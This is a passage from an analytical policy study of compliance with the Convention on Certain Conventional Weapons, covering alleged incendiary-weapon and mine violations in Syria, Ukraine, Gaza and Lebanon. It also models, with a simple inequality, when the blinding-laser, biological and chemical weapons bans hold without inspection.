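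日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese article based on the adopted final document, gives the most detailed account of the outcome on existing rules. It reports that the parties adopted neither an agenda nor rules of procedure and could not formally review how the Convention and its protocols were working. But they extended the talks on autonomous weapons to 2028 and added one full-time post to the Implementation Support Unit to handle a growing workload.

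The article mentions no decision on compliance reports, the pool of experts or consultation. The parties adopted a final declaration without its preamble. The declaration may contain the usual appeal for reports, but the parties still missed their main opportunity in five years to examine whether the 2006 mechanism works. The next annual meeting is due on 10–12 November 2027, and the next review conference in 2031.

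### Why so many states do not report

Low capacity explains part of the record. A small foreign ministry may have one person for all disarmament treaties, and that person may change every two years. Between March and August 2026, for example, the Arms Trade Treaty's secretariat received 11 overdue annual reports, all from the Bahamas, Samoa and Seychelles. Five were from Seychelles. Governments that submit several years of overdue reports at once were probably willing to report but lacked the staff or help to do it.

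But a lack of capacity cannot explain why the 34 states have reported less than half the time. One of them has submitted eight of a possible 18 reports, so it is evidently able to prepare them. Eight of the 34 are European. The governments that reported under Protocol V in 2021 but skipped the compliance report also had staff who could complete one. A state with nothing new to report can send a summary sheet, which takes very little work once the first full report exists.

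For these states, low priority is a better explanation. An official with several reports to write will probably start with those that a treaty requires, and the higher rates under the protocols are consistent with that. Low priority may also explain why some states have never reported, since even an overworked ministry has had 18 years to complete five short forms once.

Governments may also see nothing to gain from reporting. Nobody checks the reports, the annual meeting hardly discusses them, and a state that sends none faces no penalty. A government that candidly reported badly trained troops or doubtful munitions could embarrass itself, while a rival could write "no change" and face no questions. This does not fully explain the record, because about 50 governments still report every year. Most are European, and the European Union had argued for a stronger mechanism in 2001. They may report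 out of routine, to set an example, or to be seen as reliable.

The lack of any reward therefore explains why the reports contain little detail better than it explains why so few are submitted. A government can appear cooperative by submitting a form that repeats last year's answers, and it gains nothing by adding test results or describing a prosecution. More appeals might bring in more such forms. The parties could instead choose a few reports each year and question the governments that wrote them, since the 2006 decision already lets the annual meeting consider matters arising from the reports. Any party could block this, including one due to be questioned.

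## Alleged violations of the incendiary and mine rules

Governments and campaign groups have accused several states of breaking the rules on incendiary weapons and mines. To show that an attack breached a protocol, an accuser must show that the protocol bound the attacker, covered the weapon and prohibited that way of using it. An attack that burns or maims civilians may not breach the protocol if the attacker never accepted it or the weapon falls outside its definitions, though the attack may still break other laws of war. If nobody can show who carried out the attack or what the target was, the allegation remains unproven, but it may still be true.

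The table shows which of the states involved had accepted the relevant protocol by the time of the attacks.

| Attacks | Protocol | Parties | Not a party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incendiary weapons in Syria, since 2012 | III | Russia | Syria |
| Incendiary weapons in Ukraine, since 2022 | III | Russia, Ukraine | – |
| White phosphorus in Gaza and Lebanon, since 2023 | III | Lebanon, Palestine | Israel |
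| Mines in Ukraine, since 2022 | Amended II | Russia, Ukraine | – |

### Syria

Syrian government forces began using incendiary weapons in populated areas in 2012, and the attacks became more frequent after Russia joined the war in September 2015, according to *Standing Firm against Incendiary Weapons* (2019). The report is by Human Rights Watch, a New York campaign group that investigates abuses in war, and the International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School. Both want stricter rules on these weapons.

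By November 2019 the campaign group's researchers had identified about 150 attacks by Syria and Russia, 27 of them in May and June of that year. They compared videos and photographs from residents, rescue workers and activists with witness accounts, weapon remnants and satellite images. The satellite images showed that an attack at Khan Sheikhoun on 25 May 2019 burned about 175,000 square metres of farmland. The researchers could not investigate attacks that nobody had filmed or reported, so the true number is probably higher.

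One of the worst attacks hit Kafr Batna, a town near Damascus, on 16 March 2018. Syrian rescue workers reported that an aircraft had dropped a bomb carrying incendiary submunitions, killing at least 61 people and injuring more than 200. The attack breached Protocol III's ban on incendiary air attacks in populated areas if the aircraft was Russian, but not if it was Syrian, because Syria has never joined the Convention. The memorandum attributes the 150 attacks to "the Syrian-Russian military alliance", which leaves open who carried out each one.

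In June 2016 the Russian state broadcaster RT accidentally showed incendiary cluster bombs mounted on a Russian aircraft at Russia's base in Syria. The footage is good evidence that Russia had the weapons there, but it does not show where the aircraft dropped them. A UN commission of inquiry, which reports to the Human Rights Council and has no connection with the Convention, listed incendiary bombs among the munitions that pro-government forces used against eastern Aleppo in 2016. The term "pro-government forces" covers both the Syrian and Russian air forces.

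In October 2023 there was less doubt about who was responsible. Human Rights Watch's *Shortcomings of Protocol III on Incendiary Weapons* describes photographs and videos of incendiary rocket attacks by Syrian government forces on four towns and villages on four different days. But Syria was still not a party to the protocol, so even conclusive evidence against its army could not establish a breach.

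Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, wrote to the campaign group that improper use of incendiary weapons had caused significant humanitarian damage in Syria, but he did not accept that Russia was responsible. At the Convention's annual meeting in 2018, Croatia spoke of the weapons' "gruesome effects" on victims in Syria, and New Zealand said it was "gravely concerned". The meeting's final report recorded the concerns of "a number of" parties but did not name Syria or Russia.

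### Incendiary weapons in Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine are both parties to Protocol III, so it applies to attacks by either, but assigning responsibility for an attack requires knowing which of them carried it out. Human Rights Watch counted at least 147 attacks with ground-launched incendiary weapons between February 2022 and October 2023. It tracked 133 videos of such attacks in at least seven regions, but could not attribute any particular attack to either side because both armies have the same 122-millimetre incendiary rockets.

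Even if researchers could identify the launcher, they would still need to know what was on the ground, because Protocol III permits some ground-launched attacks on military targets near civilians. A night video of burning fragments falling on a town does not show whether soldiers were below, how close civilians were or what the gunners knew. The 147 attacks may therefore include many breaches, but the videos alone do not prove them.

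In March 2022 Ukraine's president accused Russia of using phosphorus bombs, and the Kremlin's spokesman replied that Russia had never violated international conventions. He offered no firing records or other evidence that outsiders could check.

The evidence is much stronger for an attack on a cancer hospital in the southern city of Kherson. Human Rights Watch (2025) verified a video dated 18 November 2024 in which a drone drops two improvised incendiary weapons on two vehicles in the hospital grounds, setting both on fire. A photograph that Kherson's prosecutors published the same day shows that the vehicles were ambulances. The video came from a Telegram channel affiliated with the Russian military, the attackers' own side. In a second video from such a channel, dated two days later, a drone drops a small bottle-shaped munition through a hole in the roof of a shop.

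The hospital attack comes close to a proven breach of Protocol III. The weapon arrived by air and was evidently meant to start a fire. The protocol prohibited the attack outright if the ambulances were civilian. Even if Russia could show that soldiers were using them, the attack would still have been unlawful as long as this part of the city was inhabited. Russia could dispute the origin of the video or the identity of the drone's operator, but it would need more than a general denial.

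Other attacks may have been lawful. Human Rights Watch also analysed five videos from September 2024 to January 2025 that appear to show incendiary weapons, launched by rocket artillery or by "dragon drones", which spread a burning compound over a wide area. In September 2024 Ukrainian units published their own videos of such drones setting fire to tree lines where Russian soldiers were sheltering. Protocol III prohibits attacks on forests and other plant cover unless the plants conceal soldiers. Ireland (2017) asked the parties to clarify this exception, along with the terms "feasible precautions" and "clear separation", but they have not done so.

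In a working paper for the 2024 meeting, Ukraine accused Russia of using incendiary weapons, mines and booby-traps in violation of the Convention. No body examined the hospital video or asked Russia to account for it.

### White phosphorus in Gaza and Lebanon

White phosphorus ignites when exposed to oxygen. Armies use it mainly to create smoke or light, but it burns deep into flesh, and treated wounds can reignite when doctors remove the bandages. In January 2009 Israeli forces used it over populated parts of Gaza. According to Human Rights Watch and the International Human Rights Clinic, it caused civilian casualties and damaged buildings including a school, a market, a hospital and a warehouse for humanitarian aid.

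Israel at first denied using white phosphorus, then acknowledged it and said the munitions were lawful. A UN fact-finding mission accepted that international law did not ban the substance, but found that Israeli forces had been "systematically reckless" in deciding to use it in built-up areas. In 2013 the Israeli military told the country's High Court that it would stop using white phosphorus in populated areas, with two exceptions it would disclose only to the judges.

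New allegations followed in October 2023, when Human Rights Watch verified videos of artillery-fired white phosphorus bursting over the port of Gaza City and two rural places on the border with Lebanon. The Israeli military called the accusation about Gaza "unequivocally false". It said that its main smoke shells contained no white phosphorus, and that other shells that did were legal and used for smokescreens. In December *The Washington Post* reported that its journalist had found the remains of white phosphorus shells in the Lebanese village of Dheira, with production codes that matched American stocks from 1989 and 1992.

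*Uncontrolled Burn* (Docherty, 2026) documents 23 verified Israeli uses of white phosphorus in southern Lebanon between March and May 2026. It concludes that Israel's airburst attacks over populated areas since 2023 were indiscriminate and therefore violated the laws of war.

If Docherty is right, Israel broke a general rule that protects civilians whatever weapon is used. Israel has never accepted Protocol III, so it did not breach it. Lebanon and Palestine have accepted the protocol, but that gives them no right to hold Israel to it. Even if Israel joined, the protocol might still not apply, because it covers only munitions "primarily designed" to set fires or burn people, and most white phosphorus munitions have another main purpose.

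The Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, a group of mostly Muslim-majority states, disputes the second point. In a 2024 working paper that Human Rights Watch excerpts, it argued that Israel's targeted use of white phosphorus in populated areas made it an incendiary weapon under the protocol. Under this interpretation, a shell's classification depends on what the attacker wanted to achieve with it. Shane Reeves, an American military lawyer whom Human Rights Watch and the International Human Rights Clinic cite, took the opposite view in 2010, holding that the protocol's definition excluded white phosphorus even when an army used it solely to burn.

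Reeves's reading fits the text better, because the definition describes a weapon or munition and does not mention how an army uses it. But Human Rights Watch's *Statement on Protocol III on Incendiary Weapons, CCW Fourth Review Conference* (2011) lists Australia, Belarus, Germany, the Holy See and Qatar among the states that had just discussed white phosphorus as an incendiary weapon under the protocol. Human Rights Watch was opposing a proposal to delete white phosphorus from the conference's review of the protocols.

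The lack of inspection is a smaller problem here than the disputed definition of an incendiary weapon. Investigators can prove from fragments and burns that a shell contained white phosphorus, but the parties would have to agree on an interpretation or an amendment to settle whether the definition covers such shells.

### Mines in Ukraine

Amended Protocol II binds both Russia and Ukraine and permits anti-personnel mines within limits. Ukraine had also accepted the 1997 treaty that bans them, but Russia has not joined it. Using the same mine could therefore be unlawful for Ukraine but lawful for Russia.

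In March 2022 Ukrainian deminers photographed a new Russian mine, the POM-3, in the Kharkiv region. Rockets scatter it, and a seismic sensor sets it off when someone walks nearby. Ukraine did not have the mine, so its type was enough to suggest that Russian forces had used it. But the POM-3 reportedly destroys itself within a day, and Amended Protocol II allows remotely delivered mines that self-destruct and deactivate reliably enough. To show a breach, investigators would need evidence that the mines fell short of the technical standards, that Russian forces aimed them at civilians or used them indiscriminately, or that they failed to warn civilians when they could have.

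The best-documented allegation against Ukraine concerns Izium, a city in the same region. Russian forces occupied Izium for several months in 2022, and Human Rights Watch reported in January 2023 that Ukrainian forces had fired rockets carrying small plastic PFM mines into and around the city. Its researchers interviewed more than 100 people, including victims, doctors and deminers. Health workers said they had treated nearly 50 civilians for mine injuries, about half of whom had lost a foot or lower leg, an injury typical of these mines. In March 2023 the UN's commission of inquiry on Ukraine also concluded that Ukrainian forces had likely used rocket-delivered anti-personnel mines in Izium.

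If those findings are correct, Ukraine breached the 1997 treaty. Whether it also breached Amended Protocol II depends partly on the version of the mine. The original PFM-1 has no self-destruct mechanism, so a party to the protocol may not scatter it anywhere. A later version has one and might come closer to meeting the protocol's standard. Ukraine's defence ministry said that the country respected its obligations, but that until the war was over it would not discuss the types of weapons it used.

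Varella and Acheson (2023), in *CCW Operates in the Dark for Lowest Common Denominator Outcomes*, report that at the annual meeting of the Convention's parties in November 2023, the United Kingdom spoke for 46 delegations about Russia's alleged failure to comply, particularly its use of mines. Several governments accused or suspected Russia of directing mines and other explosive devices against civilians. Russia in turn condemned Ukraine's use of mines. The number of accusers shows how governments were aligned but is not evidence about any particular minefield.

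The president of Amended Protocol II's annual conference can select articles of the protocol for special attention, but according to a CCW conference document, the parties must approve the selection. A president who wanted to examine remotely delivered mines in Ukraine would therefore probably need both Russia and Ukraine to agree.

### The attempt to discuss Protocol III

The parties came closest to a collective response on incendiary weapons in December 2016. In the declaration of the Fifth Review Conference, reproduced by Human Rights Watch, they condemned all incendiary attacks on civilians or civilian property. They also condemned any other use of these weapons that broke the laws of war, including Protocol III "where applicable".

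Earlier documents had been more cautious. In 2011 and 2012 the parties only noted some states' concerns about the "offensive use" of white phosphorus against civilians, and added that they did not agree on the matter. From 2013 to 2015 they noted concerns about "allegations" of incendiary attacks. In 2016 they condemned such attacks for the first time and referred to a "recent growing number of reports". However, they did not endorse the reports, name a country or find that anyone had carried out an unlawful attack, so Russia could join the consensus while its aircraft were operating in Syria.

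The parties then disagreed for ten years about whether to discuss the subject further. The table lists the requests and their results, taken mainly from the same collection of final documents and from states' working papers.

| Year | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Put incendiary weapons on the next meeting's agenda | The parties agreed |
| 2017 | Keep the item; Ireland suggested a full day | The parties kept the item |
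| 2018 | Keep the item for 2019 | A few states objected, most vocally Russia, and the item disappeared |
| 2019 | Restore the item | The report recorded both views |
| 2021 | Informal consultations, proposed by Ireland | Cuba and Russia rejected them |
| 2022 | The same, proposed by Switzerland for six states | Russia blocked them |
| 2023 | The same, proposed by eight states | The final report did not mention incendiary weapons |
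| 2024 | The same, proposed by ten states, with an agenda item for 2025 | Russia blocked them |
| 2025 | – | The meeting lasted 31 minutes and had no debate |

In 2021 Ireland proposed only that the chair hold informal consultations between two annual meetings on how states were implementing Protocol III and how to persuade more of them to join. The proposal did not provide for investigating attacks. Many states supported it, according to the International Human Rights Clinic (2022). After Cuba and Russia rejected it, the conference repeated the 2016 condemnation almost word for word but dropped the phrase about a growing number of reports. In 2022 the final report omitted the subject for the first time since 2011.

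Russia had given its reasons in 2018, when it argued that any problems came from poor implementation of the protocol and that further discussion would add nothing, according to Human Rights Watch and the International Human Rights Clinic. The first point supports Ireland's proposal, since consultations on implementation would have addressed the problem Russia identified. But Russia may have expected the consultations to go beyond implementation. At least seven states had called in 2018 for the protocol to be strengthened or amended, and informal consultations could have helped them prepare an amendment. An amendment would have required consensus, however, so Russia could have taken part in the talks and still blocked it.

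Austria and seven other states complained in their *Working paper on Incendiary Weapons* (2023) that the annual meetings no longer provided a "dedicated space" for Protocol III. They said that some parties were misusing consensus, which should protect vital national interests and not serve "to veto discussions". Austria and eight other states repeated the complaint in their *Working Paper on Incendiary Weapons* (2024), and Brazil joined a revised version. The United Kingdom and the European Union attributed the missing agenda item to a single party's opposition, and the European Union named Russia.

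States could still make accusations under other headings. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 Meeting of CCW High Contracting Parties* lists a Russian paper on compliance with the laws of war during what Russia calls its special military operation in Ukraine. Ukraine submitted a paper on obstacles to implementing the Convention. Lebanon also submitted a paper, and the Arab Group's paper concerned alleged Israeli violations in the Palestinian territory and Lebanon.

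Russia therefore raised compliance in a war at the same forum where it blocked a discussion of Protocol III. Its position was at least partly consistent, because it objected to a standing item on one protocol and to accusations from observers, and neither objection rules out a government submitting its own paper. In practice, this let each government publish its case without having to answer questions about it. Reaching Critical Will's list of speakers shows that Russia and Ukraine both spoke repeatedly at the start of the meeting, before it switched to informal mode.

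In 2025 there was no opportunity even for that. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2025 Meeting of CCW High Contracting Parties* includes only one speaker besides the chair, the United States. The ten states had wanted consultations that would have ended with a report to this meeting.

The 2026 review conference was the next opportunity. The United Nations' transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* shows that, at the preparatory meeting in September, the chair planned time for the existing protocols but limited each delegation to three rights of reply of two minutes each, so a state had at most six minutes to answer accusations. Russia complained that the parties had failed since 2023 to settle the role of observers, and said that European Union countries in particular had reacted badly to a possible compromise.

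The day before the conference, Løvold reported in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty talks* (2026) that diplomats expected Russia to object to observers speaking, which could delay substantive debate by a day or more. The dispute did disrupt the opening on 16 November, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Løvold's account of the final night covers only autonomous weapons and mentions no decision to hold consultations on incendiary weapons.

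Supporters of stronger rules have started to turn to other forums. Human Rights Watch's *White Phosphorus* (2026) urged states to take up the subject at the UN General Assembly's disarmament meeting in October. The Assembly includes every UN member and can decide by vote, so Russia could not block a debate there by itself. But a resolution would not amend Protocol III or bind Israel and Syria to it.

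### What inspectors could have changed

Other governments could learn of these attacks without inspectors. Residents filmed them, rescue workers counted the dead, doctors treated the wounds, and journalists, campaign groups and UN inquiries compiled the evidence. Some of the evidence appeared on the day of the attack. But the Convention had no way to reach a finding that the parties would accept, or to decide how to respond.

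Routine inspection of depots would have made little difference to how these wars were fought, since Protocol III lets its parties keep incendiary weapons. Russia would also have been unlikely to admit an inspection team to its base in Syria, given that it would not agree to informal talks in Geneva.

Syria's chemical weapons are a harder test because inspectors did have access. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and inspectors oversaw the removal of about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. International investigators later concluded that the Syrian government had released sarin at Khan Sheikhoun in April 2017. Inspection greatly reduced the stockpile but did not end the attacks. Russia vetoed the renewal of the investigators' mandate in the Security Council.

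The members of that treaty had another option, however, because they can decide by vote. In 2018 they gave their own organisation the power to identify those responsible for attacks in Syria, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. The punishment was mild and came four years after the attack, but it rested on an official finding that Syria could reject but not block. Under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a state accused of burning a hospital's ambulances can also block the finding.

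A power to investigate would have helped more in some cases than in others. At Kafr Batna, where the main question was whose aircraft dropped the bomb, flight records or radar data might have shown whose it was. For the 147 rocket attacks in Ukraine, investigators would have needed firing records from two armies at war, and neither was likely to hand them over. In southern Lebanon, investigators could have established what the shells contained and how close they fell to civilians, but Protocol III would still not have applied.

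The Izium finding had the best chance of affecting conduct, because Ukraine had retaken the city in September 2022, allowed investigators in and depended on foreign governments that cared about the laws of war. Russia did not cooperate with the same UN commission. Inquiries that need a state's consent will therefore tend to produce more evidence against governments that let investigators in than against those that refuse. The commission could partly correct for this by interviewing people in areas that Russian forces had left, but it could not visit the areas they still held.

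Even without an agreed finding, publicity has had some effect, at least on stated policy. Israel restricted its use of white phosphorus in 2013 after journalists, campaigners and a UN mission documented the attacks in Gaza and Israeli petitioners went to court. In 2023, videos showed the same munitions bursting over Gaza City's port. Outsiders could not tell whether the military had abandoned the policy or relied on one of its two secret exceptions.

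## When a ban can hold without verification

How well a government keeps a promise that nobody inspects depends on what it would gain by breaking the promise, how soon others would find out, and what they would do about it. A simple inequality connects these quantities, and the bans on blinding lasers, biological weapons, chemical weapons and anti-personnel mines provide a test of it.

### The gain from cheating

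Suppose a breach is worth *G* to a government. The other parties discover it in time with probability *p*, and their response then causes the government a loss of *C*. If the government keeps the gain even when caught, the breach is worth *G* − *pC* on average, so the government gains from it if *G* > *pC*.

Suppose the government gains 10 by cheating and loses 40 from the response if it is discovered in time. It breaks even when *p*, the chance of timely discovery, is 25%. If *p* is only 10%, the expected loss from the response is 4 and cheating brings an average net gain of 6. If *p* is 50%, the expected loss is 20 and cheating brings an average net loss of 10.

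*C* is the penalty the government expects, which may be far below the one its rivals threaten. If they would impose the penalty of 40 only one time in four, *C* is 10, and a cheater certain to be discovered would still be no worse off than if it had complied.

The chance of discovery needed to deter a breach is *G*/*C*, where *G* is what the violator gains from the breach and *C* is what it loses from the response. In the table, *C* is 40, and the chance that outsiders discover a breach in time is 20% without inspectors and 70% with them.

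| Gain from the breach | Chance of discovery needed | Without inspectors (20%) | With inspectors (70%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10% | Ban holds | Ban holds |
| 20 | 50% | Ban fails | Ban holds |
| 36 | 90% | Ban fails | Ban fails |

Of these three gains from cheating, inspectors change the result only when the gain is 20. The government would comply without them if the gain were 4 and cheat despite them if it were 36. If the gain were more than 40, the government would cheat even if it were certain to be caught.

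Cheating is easier to deter if the response also takes away the gain, as Nitze's definition of effective verification requires. The government then cheats only if (1 − *p*)*G* > *pC*, where *p* is the chance of discovery, *G* is the gain from cheating, and *C* is the punishment on top of the lost gain. For a gain of 20 and a punishment of 40, the chance of discovery needed to deter cheating falls from 50% to 33%.

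### The loss to the other side

A state that complies with a ban must also consider the risk that its rival will cheat. Let *B* be the value of the ban to the compliant state, *r* the chance that the rival cheats, *p* the chance that the compliant state detects the cheating in time, and *L* its loss if it detects the cheating too late. The ban is worth keeping if *B* > *r*(1 − *p*)*L*.

Suppose the ban is worth 5 to a state, its rival has a 10% chance of cheating, and the state has a 20% chance of discovering a breach in time. If the state would lose 50 by discovering it too late, the expected loss is 0.1 × 0.8 × 50 = 4, which is less than the ban is worth, so the state should stay in. If the weapon could decide a war and the loss would be 1,000, the expected loss is 80. The state would then need a 95% chance of discovering the breach in time to bring the expected loss down to 5.

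A ban without inspection depends on four conditions: a breach brings only a small gain, it is visible without inspectors, others have time to respond before they suffer serious harm, and the violator expects them to respond. A small gain can make up for poor visibility, because even a modest risk of discovery then deters. But visibility and the threat of punishment deter only in combination.

### Why states comply

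The inequality assumes that governments break treaties on purpose, after weighing the advantages. In *On compliance* (1993), the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that governments generally tend to comply and that most breaches have other causes. Treaty language may be ambiguous, a state may lack the money or officials to carry out its obligations, or it may need more time than the treaty allows. Such states need clarification and help, and threatening them with sanctions would achieve little.

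Much of the Convention's record fits this view. Seychelles' five overdue arms trade reports seem to reflect a lack of capacity, and the dispute over white phosphorus is partly about an unclear definition. But the general claim is hard to test. Chayes and Chayes themselves held that nobody can measure the overall level of compliance with international agreements, and that "states usually comply" and "states cheat when it suits them" are rival starting assumptions. Individual cases can still show which assumption works better for a particular kind of ban.

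George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 that high compliance may only show that a treaty required little. If 100 states promise not to build a weapon that 95 of them never wanted, compliance will be at least 95% even if the treaty has no effect. Judging the treaty means comparing what states do with what they would have done without it. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom called this difference the depth of cooperation, and argued that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement because states have more to gain by breaking them.

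Protocol I bans weapons that injure with fragments X-rays cannot detect. Armies had little use for such weapons, so the lack of known breaches since 1983 is almost no evidence of whether a similar ban would hold for a weapon they wanted.

James Morrow's *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007) helps explain where *C* comes from in wartime. He compared states' conduct in twentieth-century wars and found that each side's behaviour tended to follow the other's, particularly when both had ratified the relevant treaty. Compliance was better on centrally controlled decisions, such as whether to use poison gas, than on the treatment of prisoners and civilians, whom individual soldiers can abuse without orders. Reciprocity can work without a court or inspector, but only if each side can see what the other does and reply in kind.

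Treaties also differ in who sees a breach. Inspectors visit nuclear plants under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, while most human rights bodies have no comparable system. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai explains such differences partly by whether victims can easily report a breach. A prisoner's family may complain to a human rights committee, but when a government diverts plutonium, there is no victim to complain. Dai also considers whether governments share the victims' interests. This matters for the Convention because a farmer who steps on a mine can give strong evidence of a breach, but only a government can raise his case at the annual conference.

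Inspectors could raise *p* where there are no witnesses, but they may learn too much. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that monitoring has to reveal enough to show compliance without revealing so much that it endangers the state being monitored. They found this conflict in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and between the superpowers in the Cold War. Iraq had reason to fear inspections. American officials acknowledged in 1999 that their intelligence services had spied on Iraq under cover of the UN inspections.

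In the inequality, inspection counts as a separate loss to a state because it exposes secrets. If those secrets are worth more to the state than the ban, it will refuse inspectors even if it intends to comply, so a refusal is weak evidence of bad faith.

These theories differ on whether states calculate, but otherwise they mostly concern different terms of the inequality, so several can be right about the same ban. Downs and his colleagues explain why *G* may be small, Dai explains *p* and Morrow explains *C*.

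### Blinding lasers

Protocol IV, the ban on blinding lasers, looks like the Convention's greatest success. In 2016, 21 years after the parties adopted the ban, the review conference's final declaration welcomed the fact that there had been "no confirmed use" of these weapons.

Since then, several governments have reported lasers aimed at their crews. In 2018 the United States said that lasers from a Chinese base in Djibouti had caused minor eye injuries to two American airmen. In 2020 it said that a Chinese destroyer had aimed a laser at an American patrol aircraft over the Pacific, and Australia made a similar accusation in 2022. In 2023 the Philippines said that a Chinese coast guard laser had temporarily blinded sailors on one of its ships. In November 2025 Britain said that the Russian ship *Yantar* had directed lasers at its pilots. China disputed the accusations against it, and Russia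 denied threatening Britain.

None of these incidents establishes a breach. The reported injuries were minor or temporary, and Protocol IV prohibits only weapons specifically designed to blind permanently. The Convention's rules apply to armed conflict, and the countries were not at war with each other. But the incidents show that navies and coast guards are willing to point lasers at people.

The legal distinction is hard to apply because an army could own a lawful dazzler that would blind people at close range. A laser beam spreads as it travels, so its intensity falls roughly with the square of the distance. A beam that dazzles a pilot at 2 kilometres may be up to 400 times as intense at 100 metres.

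Some evidence suggests that the ban changed what armies did. In 1995 the American army was developing a rifle-mounted laser to attack enemy optical equipment, and critics warned that it could blind anyone looking through a sight. The army cancelled it in October, the same month the parties adopted Protocol IV. That year a Chinese arms manufacturer, Norinco, was marketing a laser called the ZM-87 and advertising its ability to injure eyes at 2 to 3 kilometres. Norinco reportedly stopped producing it around 2000. The two projects suggest that armies saw at least some value in such weapons.

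States gave up little by banning blinding lasers. A machine gun can disable a soldier at similar distances, and unlike a laser it works through smoke. Filters can protect eyes against known wavelengths. Dazzlers and other lawful lasers can probably do most of what an army would want from a blinding laser. Attacking soldiers' eyes directly also becomes less useful as they increasingly watch the battlefield through cameras.

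An army that blinded its enemies with lasers would also have to expect the same in return. Lasers are cheap and pilots are expensive to train, so retaliation could do serious damage, though no war has clearly tested whether that prospect deters armies.

The small military gain from blinding lasers best explains why the ban on them has succeeded. The ban probably also helped by stopping programmes before armies had built units and tactics around the weapons. Nobody knows whether it would survive if the lasers became much more useful, because that has not happened.

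### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. Breaches are hardest to see at these stages, but the convention has no inspectors. A state that suspects a breach can consult the other parties or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three depositaries, the governments that keep its official records. It signed in 1972 and soon afterwards set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes that secretly developed biological weapons while making vaccines and other civilian products. At its height, the whole weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people.

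In April 1979, four years after the treaty entered into force, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Even after these deaths, other governments could not prove the breach. When the United States asked for an explanation in 1980, the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. In 1994, after the Soviet Union had dissolved, American scientists published a study that mapped where the victims had lived and worked and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

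The first detailed inside account came from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in October 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992. Soviet leaders had therefore broken the ban for more than 14 years before foreign governments had strong evidence, which came from a defector rather than from any procedure in the treaty.

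The Soviet Union understood the rule, had skilled scientists and spent heavily on hiding the programme, so neither ambiguity nor incapacity caused the breach. Chayes and Chayes' explanation therefore fails in the case where a breach was potentially most dangerous. South Africa, another party, also ran a smaller secret programme in the 1980s and early 1990s.

The lack of inspection may have given the Soviet Union a further motive for its programme. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks, but some Soviet scientists later said they had believed the American programme continued in secret. Without inspection, the United States could not prove them wrong. When an honest state cannot show that it is honest, its rival's estimate of *r* rises, and the rival may start to cheat because it thinks it is catching up.

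Western governments were willing to sign without verification mainly because they expected to lose little if the Soviet Union cheated. Nixon's advisers considered biological weapons unreliable on the battlefield and thought that nuclear weapons would deter an attack. Because this loss, *L*, was small, the governments could tolerate even a very low chance of discovering a violation. The treaty thus served American interests reasonably well, even though it did not stop the Soviet Union from breaching it and building the weapons.

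Inspectors might have found evidence of the Soviet programme. In January 1991, British and American experts visited four Soviet institutes under a private arrangement between the governments. Their hosts had cleaned equipment and restricted access, but the visitors still left convinced that the programme was offensive. But they already knew from Pasechnik where to go and what to ask. A team without such help could have assumed that a fermenter used for weapons was making vaccines.

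Negotiators spent more than six years on an inspection protocol. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheaters and would expose biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. This is an especially hard case of Coe and Vaynman's dilemma, because the equipment has legitimate uses and inspectors would have to learn a great deal about a laboratory to establish that its work was peaceful.

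### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, provides for much more inspection. Its parties declare their stocks and relevant factories, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit the declared sites. By July 2023, the parties had destroyed all declared stocks, more than 72,000 tonnes, under OPCW supervision. A state might have destroyed old weapons anyway to save money or avoid accidents, but inspection allowed its rivals to be much more confident that it had.

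The treaty provides challenge inspections for undeclared sites. Any party can request one anywhere in another party's territory. The accused state cannot refuse, and may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the team arrives at the border. The OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only within 12 hours and by a three-quarters majority (31 of its 41 members). This is even more favourable to the accuser than the commission that seven states proposed for mines in 1995, which two thirds of those voting could have stopped.

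No party has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, although the United States has repeatedly accused other parties of hiding chemical weapons programmes. Its reluctance makes sense if a request is risky. Suppose inspectors would find proof with probability *f*, proof would benefit the accuser by *V*, and a failed search would harm it by *K*. A request is worthwhile if *fV* > (1 − *f*)*K*. If *f* is 30%, *V* is 10 and *K* is 5, the expected benefit of 3 is less than the expected harm of 3.5.

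A failed search could hurt the accuser in several ways. The accused state could present the result as proof of its innocence, even if it had moved the weapons beforehand. The accuser might reveal an intelligence source by naming the right building. The council could ask the accuser to pay for an abusive request, and the accused state might demand an inspection of one of the accuser's military bases in return.

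After the nerve agent attack in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018, Britain asked the OPCW to analyse samples taken in Britain and did not demand a search in Russia. The samples were certain to contain evidence of the chemical, while a search of Russian laboratories might have found nothing. The analysis confirmed which agent the attackers had used but could not show who had sent them.

Syria's case involves a different condition, the threat of force. In August 2013, rockets carrying sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus, and the United States threatened to attack the government's forces. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention within weeks and later gave up its declared stocks. The government had for years denied having such weapons, so the threat probably explains the change better than respect for the treaty.

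The Syrian government nevertheless kept or rebuilt some capacity and used chemical weapons again. By then it was fighting for survival, so it had much to gain from using them, and from 2015 Russia protected it with aircraft and a Security Council veto. After the sarin attack at Khan Sheikhoun in April 2017, the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base. The strike destroyed some aircraft, but the loss was evidently too small to deter the government. OPCW investigators later concluded that Syrian forces killed 43 people with chlorine in Douma in April 2018.

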